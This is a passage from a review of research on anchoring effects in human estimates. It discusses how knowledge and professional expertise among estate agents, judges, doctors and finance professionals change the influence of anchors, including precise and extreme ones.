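An obviously wrong anchor has the same effect as telling people which way to adjust. In another experiment, 127 students answered eight questions and could then revise their answers for a prize. They moved further from clearly implausible anchors, such as an average July temperature of 43°F in Los Angeles, and if anything slightly closer to plausible ones (p = .055). Experts can recognise more anchors as implausible than novices can, so trying harder may help experts and do little for novices. If so, we might expect larger differences between them when the stakes are high.

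Knowing the direction may have a smaller effect than these results suggest. The metastudy found that directional information had only a small effect or none, and Röseler and colleagues found large anchoring effects on river lengths even though they had told participants the direction. Knowing the direction may help with some questions, but anchors can still have a large effect.

### Comparing with the anchor or merely seeing it

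Englich gave 112 participants information about the prices of either cars or kitchens, then showed them a high or low anchor and asked them to estimate the average price of a German midsize car. Some first compared the price with the anchor (standard anchoring), as in nearly all of the experiments described so far. For others, the anchor was only brought to mind before the estimate (basic anchoring). The information about car prices changed the size of the basic anchoring effect but not the standard one.

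Englich had predicted this, and it fits the selective accessibility model, in which people start searching their memory for facts that agree with the anchor only when they make the comparison.

This is hard to reconcile with the population experiments, in which students explicitly compared every country with the anchor and the lesson still protected them. It also conflicts with Smith's experiment on car prices, at least if his students made the comparison in the usual way. Perhaps Englich's participants already had a fair idea of what cars cost, so the information narrowed their range very little. The sample was also small, with 112 people divided among eight combinations of lesson, anchor and procedure. Fourteen people per combination is too few to show that a lesson has no effect. It seems safer to conclude that the comparison can make knowledge less useful without always making it useless.

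### Training people in a perceptual task

When people estimate populations or prices in this kind of experiment, they can partly remember the answer and partly work it out, and it is difficult to tell which they are doing. In *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, Mayer and Rebholz instead used a perceptual task, in which people estimate a quantity from what they perceive. They trained some participants to become experts at the task before anyone saw an anchor, and varied how extreme the anchors were and how relevant they were to the task.

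In two experiments with 567 participants in total, trained participants were less anchored than untrained ones. More extreme anchors had stronger effects. These experiments are the best evidence so far that knowledge reduces anchoring, because they were preregistered, had much larger samples than the older experiments, and used a task very different from recalling facts.

The experiments were also meant to decide between three theories. The results fit insufficient adjustment if training narrowed the range of answers that participants found plausible, and they fit scale distortion if training gave participants a firmer idea of what the numbers meant. They fit selective accessibility less well, since on that theory knowledge need not weaken an anchor and may even strengthen it. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* concludes that the experiments do not clearly support any of the theories.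 One reason for caution is that training in a perceptual task may improve both people's judgement of what they perceive and their use of the scale. An experiment would have to train these separately to show which one protects people from anchoring.

Whether the effect of extreme anchors supports this theory depends on how wide the participants' plausible ranges were. If people stop at the edge of their plausible range, all anchors beyond the same edge should lead to the same estimate. Extreme anchors should therefore have a stronger effect than moderate ones only if the moderate ones were inside the range for many participants.

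The reported results for relevance changed over time. *The influence of expertise on the anchoring effect*, a project page from IWM, the Tübingen institute where Mayer works, reported early on that relevant anchors had larger effects than irrelevant ones. Mayer and Rebholz later called the result inconclusive in both experiments, and the preprint reports no effect. If relevance made no difference, this would count against Bayesian weighting, on which people should give an irrelevant number no weight. But failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, and less informative anchors did have weaker effects in the metastudy. Mayer and Rebholz planned a third experiment with a different kind of task, in which people judge from cues.

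### How a short lesson differs from expertise

These experiments show that knowledge can reduce anchoring, but what participants learned was unusually close to the answer. In the second population experiment, students in the full group had just seen the true population of every country they had to estimate. The distribution group had seen the same figures without the country names, so all six correct answers were on their list. Professionals rarely have such a list. Estate agents who look up recent sales of similar houses come closest, but they don't know that one of the prices is the right one.

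A list of figures might also reduce anchoring without teaching people anything about the subject, because the dozen other numbers it puts in their heads could compete with the anchor. Researchers could test this by giving people a badly unrepresentative list, such as the populations of only very small countries. If the list still reduced anchoring but made estimates less accurate, then having a narrow range in mind protects people from the anchor even if the range is wrong. Experts who have learned the wrong lesson from unusual cases could likewise resist anchors and still estimate inaccurately.

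The students were also tested straight after the lesson, and both groups had been told that what they learned would be useful later. This would have encouraged the students who had seen populations to rely on their list and ignore a number they knew was arbitrary. Outside the laboratory, people have to remember what they know without a hint. The gains in accuracy from learning populations lasted four months, so the protection against anchors could plausibly last too, but that is a guess.

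This kind of teaching could still have practical uses. Jurors in personal injury trials tend to award more money when the plaintiff asks for more, and most of them don't know how large such awards usually are. Telling them the amounts awarded in several earlier cases would give them the metric knowledge they lack. Judging by the distribution group, the amounts might help even without descriptions of the cases.

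Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024), in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, argue that estimating real quantities draws on knowledge of the subject and also on basic number skills, in particular how people map written numbers onto magnitudes. When researchers assign lessons at random, people with good number skills are spread roughly evenly across the groups. Comparing estate agents or judges with students gives no such guarantee, so a difference in anchoring might come from the skills that got people into the profession as much as from anything they learned there.

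## Professionals judging within their own field

Estate agents, judges and doctors have spent years learning about the things they estimate, while participants in the teaching experiments had only minutes. Researchers have shown high and low anchors to members of these professions, and the anchors have shifted their estimates nearly every time. Researchers who have pooled the studies disagree about whether professionals are anchored less than novices.

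### Estate agents and the listing price

In the best-known study, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents and students in Arizona look round houses for sale. Everyone received a ten-page packet with the information agents normally use to value a house, including recent sales in the neighbourhood. The packets differed only in the house's listing price, which was as much as 12 percent above or below its appraised value. Listing prices ranged from $65,900 to $83,900 for the first house and from $119,900 to $149,900 for the second.

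| House and group | Estimate after lowest listing price | Estimate after highest listing price | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First house, 48 students | $63,571 | $72,196 | 0.48 |
| First house, 21 agents | $67,811 | $75,190 | 0.41 |
| Second house, 54 students | $107,916 | $138,885 | 1.03 |
| Second house, 47 agents | $114,204 | $128,754 | 0.49 |

In Northcraft and Neale's study, real estate agents were nearly as easy to anchor as students on the first house. On the second, the students' estimates rose by as much as the listing price did, and the agents' by only half as much. The study therefore only partly supports the claim it is often cited for, that agents are as easy to anchor as amateurs. The second house had four listing prices, which left only about 12 agents for each. The agents' average estimates after the three higher prices were $126,772, $125,041 and $128,754, so almost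 all of the effect on them came from the lowest price.

Other brokers had told Northcraft and Neale that an agent's valuation would rarely be more than 5 percent off the appraised value. But the listing price alone shifted the agents' average by 11 percent on the first house and 13 percent on the second. When asked for the three main considerations behind their valuations, only about one in ten agents mentioned the listing price. The students admitted its influence more often. Northcraft and Neale could not tell whether the agents were unaware of the influence or unwilling to admit it.

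The agents were not necessarily wrong to use the listing price, since it is normally informative and they could not have known that the researchers had altered it. On the Bayesian account, an index of 0.41 would be about right if the typical error in listing prices were only a fifth larger than in the agents' own valuations. But agents who can value a house to within 5 percent, as the brokers believed, should not need to rely so heavily on the listing price.

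Later studies also found that property professionals rely on asking prices. Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, ran a field experiment with estate agents and students and found an anchoring index of 67 percent for the agents. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that negotiators who know property well often give little weight to pricing information that is hard to process and instead base their expectations on the seller's asking price.

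### Valuing a flat in an unnamed town

Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, tested a larger group of 170 Polish valuers, brokers, property managers and academics. They first asked four licensed valuers and an academic to estimate the price of a flat from a short written description, without any anchor. These estimates averaged PLN 217,000, with a standard deviation of about 13,000. They then set the anchors six standard deviations below and above the average, at PLN 139,000 and PLN 295,000. The 170 professionals read the same description, with one of the two anchors given at the end as the "proposed" price, and then estimated the price themselves.

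The average estimate was PLN 195,882 after the low anchor and PLN 267,508 after the high one, which gives an anchoring index of 71,626/156,000, or 46 percent. The middle halves of the two sets of estimates did not overlap. A few people who saw the high anchor gave very high estimates, up to PLN 550,000, which raised that group's average somewhat. With medians (PLN 190,000 and PLN 252,750) instead of averages, the index is 40 percent.

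This is good evidence that property professionals can be anchored. Kazak and colleagues also concluded that the effect appears regardless of professional experience, but their analysis can't show whether experience weakens it. They calculated each person's error as (estimate − 217,000) / 217,000 and correlated it with years of experience across everyone in the study. The correlation was close to zero (−0.01 on one measure and −0.13 on another, neither significant).

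Signed errors can hide the effect of experience on anchoring because positive and negative errors cancel out. Suppose the true value is 217,000, and beginners estimate 177,000 after the low anchor and 257,000 after the high one, while veterans estimate 207,000 and 227,000. The anchoring index is 0.51 for beginners and 0.13 for veterans, so experience greatly reduces anchoring. But the average signed error is zero in both groups, so experience has no correlation with it.

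Kazak and colleagues have published their data, so someone could still test whether the gap between the two anchor groups narrows as experience increases. The groups were not perfectly matched, though, as brokers made up 58 percent of the low-anchor group and 39 percent of the high-anchor group, while licensed valuers were more common in the high-anchor group. The study also included no laypeople, so it can't show whether professionals are anchored less than the public.

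Another limitation is that the form briefly described the local market but did not name the place. Kazak and colleagues left out the location so that knowing a particular market would not affect the results. But much of a valuer's metric knowledge is local, such as what a square metre costs in a given district. Without a location, the valuers could hardly use that knowledge, and the proposed price may have been their best clue to what sort of town they were dealing with.

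Two experiments from the 1990s suggest that knowing the local area does matter. The property researcher Julian Diaz gave American appraisers a property in an area they knew, along with an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert, and found no sign that the valuation influenced them. When Diaz and Andrew Hansz gave appraisers a property in an area they did not know, the anonymous valuation did shift their estimates. This fits the idea that metric knowledge protects people from anchoring, since these appraisers had the same training and lacked only knowledge of local prices. However, these were separate experiments and may have differed in other ways.

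### Judges and lawyers

Unlike a house, which eventually sells for some price, a prison sentence has no true value that a judge could know. Judges can know the legal limits and the sentences other courts have given in similar cases, but these still leave them a good deal of discretion.

Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, describe an experiment in which German trial judges read about an alleged rape. The judges gave an average sentence of just under 19 months when the prosecutor demanded 2 months, and nearly 30 when the prosecutor demanded 34. The gap between the sentences was about a third of the gap between the demands. Judges are supposed to consider what the prosecutor asks for, so some influence is legitimate. But Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, report another experiment in which the demand explicitly came from a computer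 science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months, again about a third of the gap between the demands.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, ran three experiments with 42, 39 and 52 legal professionals. In the first, the sentencing demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, participants were told that the demand was random. In the third, they produced the demand themselves by throwing a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 3 then sentenced a shoplifter to about 5 months on average, compared with about 8 months for those who threw a 9. The anchoring index is roughly 0.4, about the same as for Northcraft and Neale's agents, although the number those agents saw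 might have been informative.

A Bayesian would give the dice no weight, so this experiment shows a bias much more clearly than the property studies do. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack also reported that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect, but that conclusion is less secure because their samples were small even before being divided by anchor and experience.

American trial judges were also swayed by a number they should have ignored. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which judges decided how much to award a man injured in a road accident. Some had learned that his lawyer demanded $10 million at a settlement conference, a demand that is inadmissible at trial. These judges awarded $2.21 million on average, compared with $808,000 among judges who knew only that he wanted a lot of money. The medians were $1 million and $700,000, so the typical judge moved much less than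 the averages suggest, and only a small part of the way to $10 million.

### Mood and the comparison with laypeople

Most of the experiments on judges had no laypeople for comparison. Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, included both, and found that the answer depended on how people felt. Their 163 participants were students of other subjects and junior lawyers who had recently finished their law degrees and had some first experience as judges. They read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, then spent about ten minutes describing a happy or a sad event from their own lives. Next they learned that the prosecutor demanded 3 or 9 months on probation, judged whether this was too low or too high, and chose a sentence. The anchoring indices, calculated from the average sentences, were:

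| Group | After a sad memory | After a happy memory |
|---|---|---|
| Students of other subjects | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The lawyers were anchored whether they were happy or sad, while the happy students were hardly anchored. Among sad participants, the lawyers were slightly less anchored than the students, but among happy ones they were much more anchored. The lawyers were also more certain of their sentences, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 9 against 4.8 for the students.

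Englich and Soder use the selective accessibility model to explain why mood changes the effect of an anchor on novices but not on experts. Sad people tend to think more thoroughly than happy ones, so they should recall more facts that fit the anchor. Experts work in a practised way whatever their mood, so mood should not affect how they treat the anchor.

In a second experiment, 120 students in Cologne estimated either the height of the Brandenburg Gate, about which they knew little, or the average rent of a student flat, about which they knew a lot. Mood changed the anchoring effect for the Gate but not for the rent. Sad students also spent longer than happy ones comparing the Gate with its anchor, with no such difference for the rent. These results support the explanation, but the "experts" and "non-experts" were students answering different questions, so another difference between rents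 and monuments could have produced them.

The evidence for the role of mood is fairly weak. The crucial test, of whether anchor, mood and expertise interact, was only just below p = .05 in both experiments. There was also no group in a neutral mood, so it isn't clear whether happiness protected the students from anchoring or sadness made them more vulnerable to it. If the result is real, a comparison of lawyers with students could find either group more prone to anchoring depending on mood, which researchers almost never measure.

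### Doctors

Noel Brewer, Gretchen Chapman and colleagues (2007) asked doctors to compare the chance that a patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, with an irrelevant low or high percentage, and then to estimate that chance. The anchors strongly influenced the estimates but had little effect on the treatments the doctors chose. A doctor who thinks an embolism is fairly likely may well order the same test as one who thinks it is very likely.

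In *The Anchoring Effect*, a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University that pooled 84 effect sizes, Townson (2019) calculated a correlation of 0.73 between the anchor and the estimate among 191 doctors, the strongest effect in any of the professional samples included. The correlation was only 0.29 among 81 patients in the same paper, but they answered a different question, about the risk of an infection, so the difference does not show that doctors are easier to anchor.

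### Car dealers, auditors and insurers

Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) named a high or a low price for a used car, then asked 60 car mechanics and dealers to value it. They asked half of the group to give arguments against that price before valuing the car. Townson calculated a correlation between anchor and estimate of 0.64 for those who went straight to the valuation and 0.26 for those who first gave objections.

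The mechanics and dealers apparently did not think of enough such objections to resist the anchor until someone asked for them. Experts should find these objections easily, since they know how rust or a new gearbox affects the price of a car.

Other professionals' estimates have moved only a small part of the way to the anchor. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which one group of auditors judged whether management fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies, and another whether it occurred in more than 200. Their average estimates were 16.5 and 43.1, an anchoring index of only 0.14. Even so, the second group's estimate was more than two and a half times the first's, so an effect with a low index can still matter a good deal in practice.

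In another experiment, insurance professionals advised on how much to pay a student hurt in a road accident. The most they would recommend averaged $51,111 when the policy limit was $150,000 and $79,352 when it was $500,000, an anchoring index of 0.08. In a similar experiment on insurers, the anchor had no significant effect. People who settle claims presumably know that a policy limit is poor evidence of what an injury is worth.

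### Finance professionals

The clearest evidence that professionals resist anchors better than novices comes from finance. In *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases* (2008), Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen report three experiments with 300 financial market professionals in Scandinavia and 213 university students. They varied the background information that participants saw before estimating long-term stock returns. The anchoring effect was very large among the students and much smaller among the professionals, though still large enough to matter economically. The more experienced professionals also showed the effect. The professionals were unaware of how much past returns had affected their expectations.

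Experts are also unusually well placed to estimate long-term stock returns, because the public record is long, typical values change slowly, and people in the industry see them constantly. A finance professional who knows that returns usually average in the single digits has the kind of metric knowledge that protected students from anchoring in the experiments on African populations. The junior lawyers in the shoplifting case had much less to base their judgements on.

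### What the pooled results show

In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies of sentencing, damages and similar legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. They measured effects with Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation that is close to the ordinary one at these sizes. In comparisons of an anchor with no anchor, the average effect was 0.23 among professionals and 0.29 among laypeople (p = .30). In comparisons of a high anchor with a low one, it was 0.37 among professionals and 0.41 among laypeople (p = .54). Professionals were slightly less anchored in both comparisons, but the differences could be due to chance.

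Orr and Guthrie found a larger difference between experienced people and novices in negotiations, where the anchor is usually the opening offer. The correlation between the anchor and the final price was 0.37 among experienced negotiators and 0.51 among novices. Orr and Guthrie were cautious about this difference because the margins of error overlapped and few studies had used experienced negotiators.

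The 0.37 figure for experts also calls for caution. The table of studies marks only two groups as experts: 29 managers, with a correlation of 0.78, and 60 car mechanics and dealers, with 0.39. No weighted average of those two numbers can be as low as 0.37, so it is unclear where that figure comes from. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 0.52, the same as for novices. Moreover, half of the car experts had been asked for objections to the anchor, a request that had little to do with their expertise.

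Townson found the opposite. The average correlation was 0.50 in the 14 expert samples and 0.38 in the 50 amateur samples (p < .01). Townson concluded that expertise makes anchoring worse, perhaps through selective accessibility.

But about a quarter of the experts in this analysis were Brewer and colleagues' doctors. Leaving them out and recalculating from Townson's table lowers the experts' average from 0.50 to about 0.43. The remaining difference from the amateurs is 0.05, which is too small to be strong evidence given how different the studies were.

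It is more informative to look only at experiments that put professionals and novices through a similar task. Townson's table has four such pairs:

| Study | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Northcraft and Neale, first house | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Northcraft and Neale, second house | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Kaustia and colleagues, stock returns | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Englich and Soder, shoplifting | 0.28 | 0.48 |

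In three of the four direct comparisons, the professionals were less anchored, so these comparisons don't support the conclusion that expertise makes anchoring worse. The exception is the experiment on mood, where half of the students had just recalled a happy event and were barely anchored. Only the difference in finance is too large to be easily explained by chance.

### Why the studies disagree

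One reason is that researchers have counted very different people as experts. Bystranowski and colleagues included law students among the professionals because there were too few of them to form a separate group and they had already chosen the profession and begun their training. Townson usually treated students as amateurs, but counted the Cologne students estimating their own rents as experts and included them in a separate analysis of legal judgements. Trial judges, junior lawyers and student tenants know very different things, so there is no reason to expect their knowledge to protect them equally from anchoring.

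Experts and novices also did different tasks. The syntheses mostly compare experts in one set of experiments with novices in another, and Bystranowski and colleagues note that direct comparisons are rare. Townson's amateurs include people who answered trivia questions with random anchors, while the experts mostly judged detailed cases, often with a listing price or a prosecutor's demand as the anchor. Within the legal studies, Townson found a correlation of 0.47 when the anchor came with a relevant explanation and 0.31 when it was plainly irrelevant. If experts tend to see anchors that are more relevant, they will look more anchored than novices even if they are no more biased. The distance between an anchor and what an expert finds plausible also matters, but few of these studies measured it.

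Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure anchoring. For the same shift, a correlation is higher when a group's estimates vary less, and so is g, the measure in Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis. On Northcraft and Neale's second house, the agents moved about half as far as the students, with indices of 0.49 and 1.03. But the correlations were similar, at 0.52 and 0.60, probably because the agents' valuations varied less. Townson relied on correlations, as did Orr and Guthrie, and Bystranowski and colleagues used a closely related measure, so all three may have understated how much professional knowledge reduces the shift.

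Finally, an experiment may remove the advantage that professionals have in their work. *Financial forecasting in the lab and the field* (Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, 2025) compared qualified financial analysts with university students on four forecasting tasks, from simple predictions in the laboratory to forecasts of real markets over time. The two groups did about equally well on the most artificial tasks, and the analysts did better on the real ones. Financial literacy, not cognitive ability, explained the differences between the groups. If the same holds for anchoring, which the study did not test, experiments that use an unnamed town or an invented shoplifter will make professionals look more like students than they would on a real case.

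## How experts respond to extreme and very precise anchors

Researchers who compare professionals with novices usually show both groups the same anchors and measure how far their estimates shift. This method can miss differences in which anchors affect each group most. Experienced negotiators seem to respond differently from amateurs to very exact prices, such as €978,781.63, and may also respond differently to prices far from what they think something is worth.

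### Round and exact prices

Exact numbers usually seem to make stronger anchors than round ones. For example, sellers who listed houses at prices like $799,800 got higher bids than those who asked for $800,000. In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) counted 49 published studies, all of which found that more exact numbers had stronger effects. Nearly all the participants were amateurs, so the researchers ran five experiments with 1,320 people, including professionals.

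In one experiment, 223 German estate agents and 230 people with no professional negotiating experience read a detailed house listing. The agents had worked in property for 17 years on average. Some participants saw an asking price of €980,000, which has two non-zero digits. Others saw a price with three to eight non-zero digits, such as €979,000 or €978,781.63. All the prices were within about 0.1 percent of €980,000, so they differed in precision but hardly in size. Participants then made a counteroffer and gave the highest price they would pay.

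The amateurs' highest price rose by about €29,500 with each extra digit, from roughly €602,000 at two digits to €779,000 at eight. The agents' highest price rose and then fell. With d as the number of digits, the curve that Loschelder and colleagues fitted to the agents' answers is:

highest price in thousands of euros = 481 + 101.3d − 10.55d²

This gives about €641,000 at two digits, €724,000 at five and €616,000 at eight. The peak is at 4.8 digits, or 101.3 / (2 × 10.55). Counteroffers followed the same pattern.

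The researchers found a similar pattern with a diamond necklace priced at about €180,000. The highest price that 207 goldsmiths and jewellers would pay peaked when the asking price had about five precise digits, while that of 225 amateurs kept rising as the asking price became more precise. The difference in curvature between the two groups fell just short of significance in both experiments (p = .067 and .083), but was significant when Loschelder and colleagues pooled all five experiments (p < .001).

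A price with cents looks odd for a house, so another experiment used exact prices without cents. It asked 150 estate agents to imagine buying a chemical plant worth between €17 million and €25 million. The highest price the agents would pay averaged €19.6 million when the seller asked for €26,000,000, €22.0 million when the seller asked for €25,750,000, and €19.9 million at €25,748,637. Lowering the asking price by €1,363 lowered what the agents would pay by about €2.1 million. Only 83 of the agents gave a highest price, but the 142 counteroffers show the same pattern.

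Precision may matter less in general than the earlier studies suggest. If each of those 49 studies had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all 49 would detect it is 0.8⁴⁹, or about 1 in 56,000. Researchers therefore probably left some null results unpublished. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which avoids this problem, reports that precision had little or no effect.

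The metastudy may not apply to negotiations. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) found that precise numbers had more influence than round ones only when the precise numbers were relevant to the task and came from a human communicator. A seller's asking price meets both conditions, but many anchors in experiments don't come from anyone in particular.

### What an exact price suggests about the seller

One explanation for the effect of precision, known as scale granularity, is that an exact price makes people think in smaller steps. Someone who sees a car priced at $28,000 might adjust in steps of $500 or $1,000, but at $27,750 they might adjust in steps of $50 or $250 and end up closer to the asking price. This implies that more exact prices should have a stronger effect on everyone, including experts.

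Loschelder and colleagues favour another explanation, that buyers use the price to judge the seller. A fairly exact price suggests that the seller has researched what the house is worth. Amateurs draw this conclusion from any exact price, but experienced negotiators have probably learned that competent sellers don't open with a price as exact as €978,781.63, so they take it as a sign of incompetence.

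Bayesian weighting can describe this rise and fall. Suppose an agent thinks a house is worth €700,000, with a spread of €50,000. If the agent assumes an error of €50,000 in a moderately precise price of about €980,000, the price gets a weight of 0.5 and the estimate rises to €840,000. If the price is given to eight digits and the seller seems incompetent, the agent might assume an error of €100,000. The weight then falls to 0.2, and the estimate rises only to €756,000.

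To compare the explanations, the researchers asked participants to rate the seller's competence and counted the digits in their counteroffers as a sign of how finely they were adjusting. In all five experiments, the competence ratings, but not the number of digits, statistically accounted for the effect of precision. However, one of the rated statements was that the seller had proposed a fair price. People who are willing to pay more will naturally agree with that, so the ratings may partly be a result of the effect rather than its cause.

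The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which some sellers gave a reason for the exact price. Loschelder and colleagues recruited 85 mechanics and 94 salespeople from the car trade to negotiate over a year-old Peugeot. Both groups had worked with cars for similar lengths of time, but the typical salesperson negotiated 125 sales a year and the typical mechanic only one. In one version, the seller explained that the price was an expert's appraisal corrected for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. The highest prices that participants would pay were, on average:

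| Asking price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37, with the explanation | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The most precise price put off the salespeople but not the mechanics, and the explanation removed most of this negative effect (p = .007). But buyers also learned from the explanation that an expert had appraised the car, which may have made them think it was worth more, whatever they thought of the seller.

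In one experiment, 171 recruiters imagined negotiating with a job candidate who asked for about €48,000, with or without an explanation based on a salary analysis. If the explanation had simply been evidence of the candidate's worth, it should have raised the highest salary the recruiters would pay, however exact the request was. With the explanation, the average was €1,309 higher for the most exact request and €707 higher for the round one, but €793 lower for the moderately exact one. This supports the idea that an explanation mainly helps when a number is oddly exact, but the evidence is not strong because the interaction between explanation and exactness was only marginally significant (p = .079).

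Experienced negotiators probably do more than just know that exact offers can be a tactic. In three studies, Thorsteinson (2021) found that exact offers still affected the counteroffers of people who knew this.

Whether very precise prices backfire may also depend on the market. Loschelder and colleagues suggest that they may not in negotiations over stocks, where such prices are normal and so give no reason to doubt the other side.

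### A house and a motor yacht

Estate agents know more than amateurs about both negotiating and house prices. Frech, Loschelder and Friese (2019), in *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, tested which kind of expertise makes very exact prices backfire by having 400 professional estate agents negotiate over either a house or a motor yacht. The agents could use their negotiating experience on both but had specialist knowledge of prices only for the house. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data.

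The researchers measured the highest price the agents would pay and their counteroffers. They also asked the agents to rate their own and the other party's competence and knowledge of prices. For both the house and the yacht, more exact prices were stronger anchors up to a point and then backfired. If knowledge of house prices had caused this, very exact prices should have backfired only for the house. As in the earlier experiments, the competence that agents attributed to the other party seemed to explain the effect.

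This suggests that general negotiating experience is enough to make very exact prices backfire, even without knowledge of what the item sells for. The experiment with the car trade also supports this, since the mechanics knew cars well but responded to exact prices like amateurs. Neither result is conclusive. Mechanics may know how a car works without knowing what it sells for, and a yacht, like a house, is an expensive item that people usually bargain over from a fairly round asking price. The experiment with the 400 agents could also have missed a modest difference between the house and the yacht, because it divided them between two objects and several levels of precision.

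Knowing typical prices may still affect how strongly an anchor influences people. In the population experiments, learning typical values reduced anchoring. An estate agent is unlikely to know the typical price of a yacht, so the agent might distrust an oddly exact yacht price but still be easily swayed by a moderately exact one that is far too high. "Expertise" covers both knowing typical prices and recognising when a price is suspiciously exact, so simply comparing agents with the public can't show which ability causes a difference.

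### Anchors far from the market value

The metastudy found that more extreme anchors generally have larger effects. Even absurd numbers can influence people. For example, Orr and Guthrie suggest that asking people whether the average temperature in San Francisco is higher or lower than 558 degrees would probably affect their estimates of it.

In negotiations, the anchor is usually the opening offer. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues pooled 90 studies in *The Power and Peril of First Offers in Negotiations* and found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the final agreement. Ambitious first offers also led to better agreements for the people making them than moderate offers did.

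The evidence is mixed on whether experts dismiss prices far from the market value. Finance professionals who estimated stock returns were much less anchored than students, and Townson classed the anchors in that experiment as extreme. But the Polish property professionals saw proposed prices 36 percent above or below the unanchored average, and their anchoring index was about the same as that of Northcraft and Neale's agents, whose listing prices were much closer to the appraised value. If professionals dismissed distant anchors, the Polish index should have been much lower, although familiarity with the town might also have affected the result.

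Townson also compared extreme with plausible anchors across studies, and found average correlations between anchor and estimate of 0.42 and 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting the samples in Townson's table by expertise and weighting them by size gives:

| Participants | Plausible anchors | Extreme anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals and other experts | 0.43 (9 samples) | 0.60 (2 samples) |
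| Amateurs | 0.47 (6 samples) | 0.38 (6 samples) |

These figures can't show how experts in general respond to extreme anchors, because they include only two expert samples, whose results differ widely. Extreme anchors seem to work better on experts here, the opposite of what one would expect, but the correlation was 0.73 for doctors who judged the chance of a pulmonary embolism and 0.27 for a much smaller group of finance professionals.

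Experiments that vary both expertise and anchor extremity are much more informative. Mayer and Rebholz did this in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*. They report an effect of training and an effect of extremity, but these do not show whether training helped more against extreme anchors than against moderate ones.

The effect of an anchor's precision may also depend on how extreme the anchor is. Loschelder, Stuppi and Trötschel (2013), in *€14,875?!*, proposed that exactness makes an ambitious first offer seem more plausible and therefore more effective. Experienced negotiators might instead take an ambitious price with cents in it as further evidence that the seller is incompetent. The experiments on very exact prices can't test this because they barely varied how high the price was.

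### Studies that use only one distance

Many studies use a single pair of anchors, so they can show whether experts and novices differ at that distance but not at others. Consider again the novice who thinks a river is between 500 and 1,500 kilometres long and the expert who thinks it is between 900 and 1,100. If both stop at the first plausible value they reach, their estimates differ as follows:

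| Anchors (km) | Novice's gap between estimates | Novice's index | Expert's gap between estimates | Expert's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 and 1,050 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 800 and 1,200 | 400 | 1 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 500 and 1,500 | 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 100 and 1,900 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 200 | 0.11 |

Researchers who used only the closest anchors would correctly conclude that expertise makes no difference at those distances, while those who used only the most distant anchors would correctly conclude that it reduces anchoring there by four fifths. The table also shows that a more extreme anchor can have a larger effect in kilometres but a lower index, so studies that use different measures may seem to disagree about extremity when they don't.

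Testing anchors at a second distance helps to distinguish between explanations. If experts stop adjusting at the edge of their plausible range, the gap between their estimates for high and low anchors should stop growing once the anchors are outside that range. If they give every anchor the same weight, as in the simplest Bayesian account, the gap should keep growing in proportion to the distance.

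Researchers need to test anchors at three or more distances from a realistic value to find out whether the effect on experts rises and then falls, as it would if experts came to distrust whoever suggested an absurd number. Loschelder and colleagues could easily have missed such a pattern when they studied precision. If they had compared only the roundest and the most exact price for the chemical plant, they would have found no significant difference in what the agents would pay (p = .789), and might have concluded that precision doesn't affect experts.

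## Experience of buying, selling and market prices

The car salespeople who distrusted very exact prices had worked with cars for about as long as the mechanics but had negotiated far more sales. Their transaction experience (buying, selling or pricing a particular kind of good) seems to have mattered separately from their knowledge of cars.

Trading could weaken anchoring in several ways. People who see many prices learn the usual range, which is the kind of knowledge that protected students in the experiments on African populations. They also get feedback, since a buyer who offers too little does not get the goods. And traders who base their prices on irrelevant numbers lose money, so they have a reason to improve or quit. If the traders most influenced by anchors quit, the dealers who remain will resist anchors even if they learned nothing from trading.

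Experience may also fail to help. Most people buy a house only a few times in their lives, and the prices they remember from last time are out of date. Buyers who pay too much rarely find out, because nobody tells them what the seller would have accepted.

### Arbitrary prices for ordinary goods

Economists took an interest in anchoring partly because of a 2003 paper by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. MBA students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers, said whether they would buy various wines, computer accessories, books and chocolates for that many dollars each, and then gave the most they would pay for each item. Students with higher numbers offered more, and those with numbers in the top fifth typically offered about three times as much as those with numbers in the bottom fifth.

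The students' prices still made sense relative to one another, with nearly everyone offering more for a rare wine than for an average one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this combination coherent arbitrariness. People know how goods compare but not what any of them is worth in money, so a random number can set the general level of their prices while the differences between them stay sensible. In the terms of the population experiments, they have mapping knowledge without metric knowledge.

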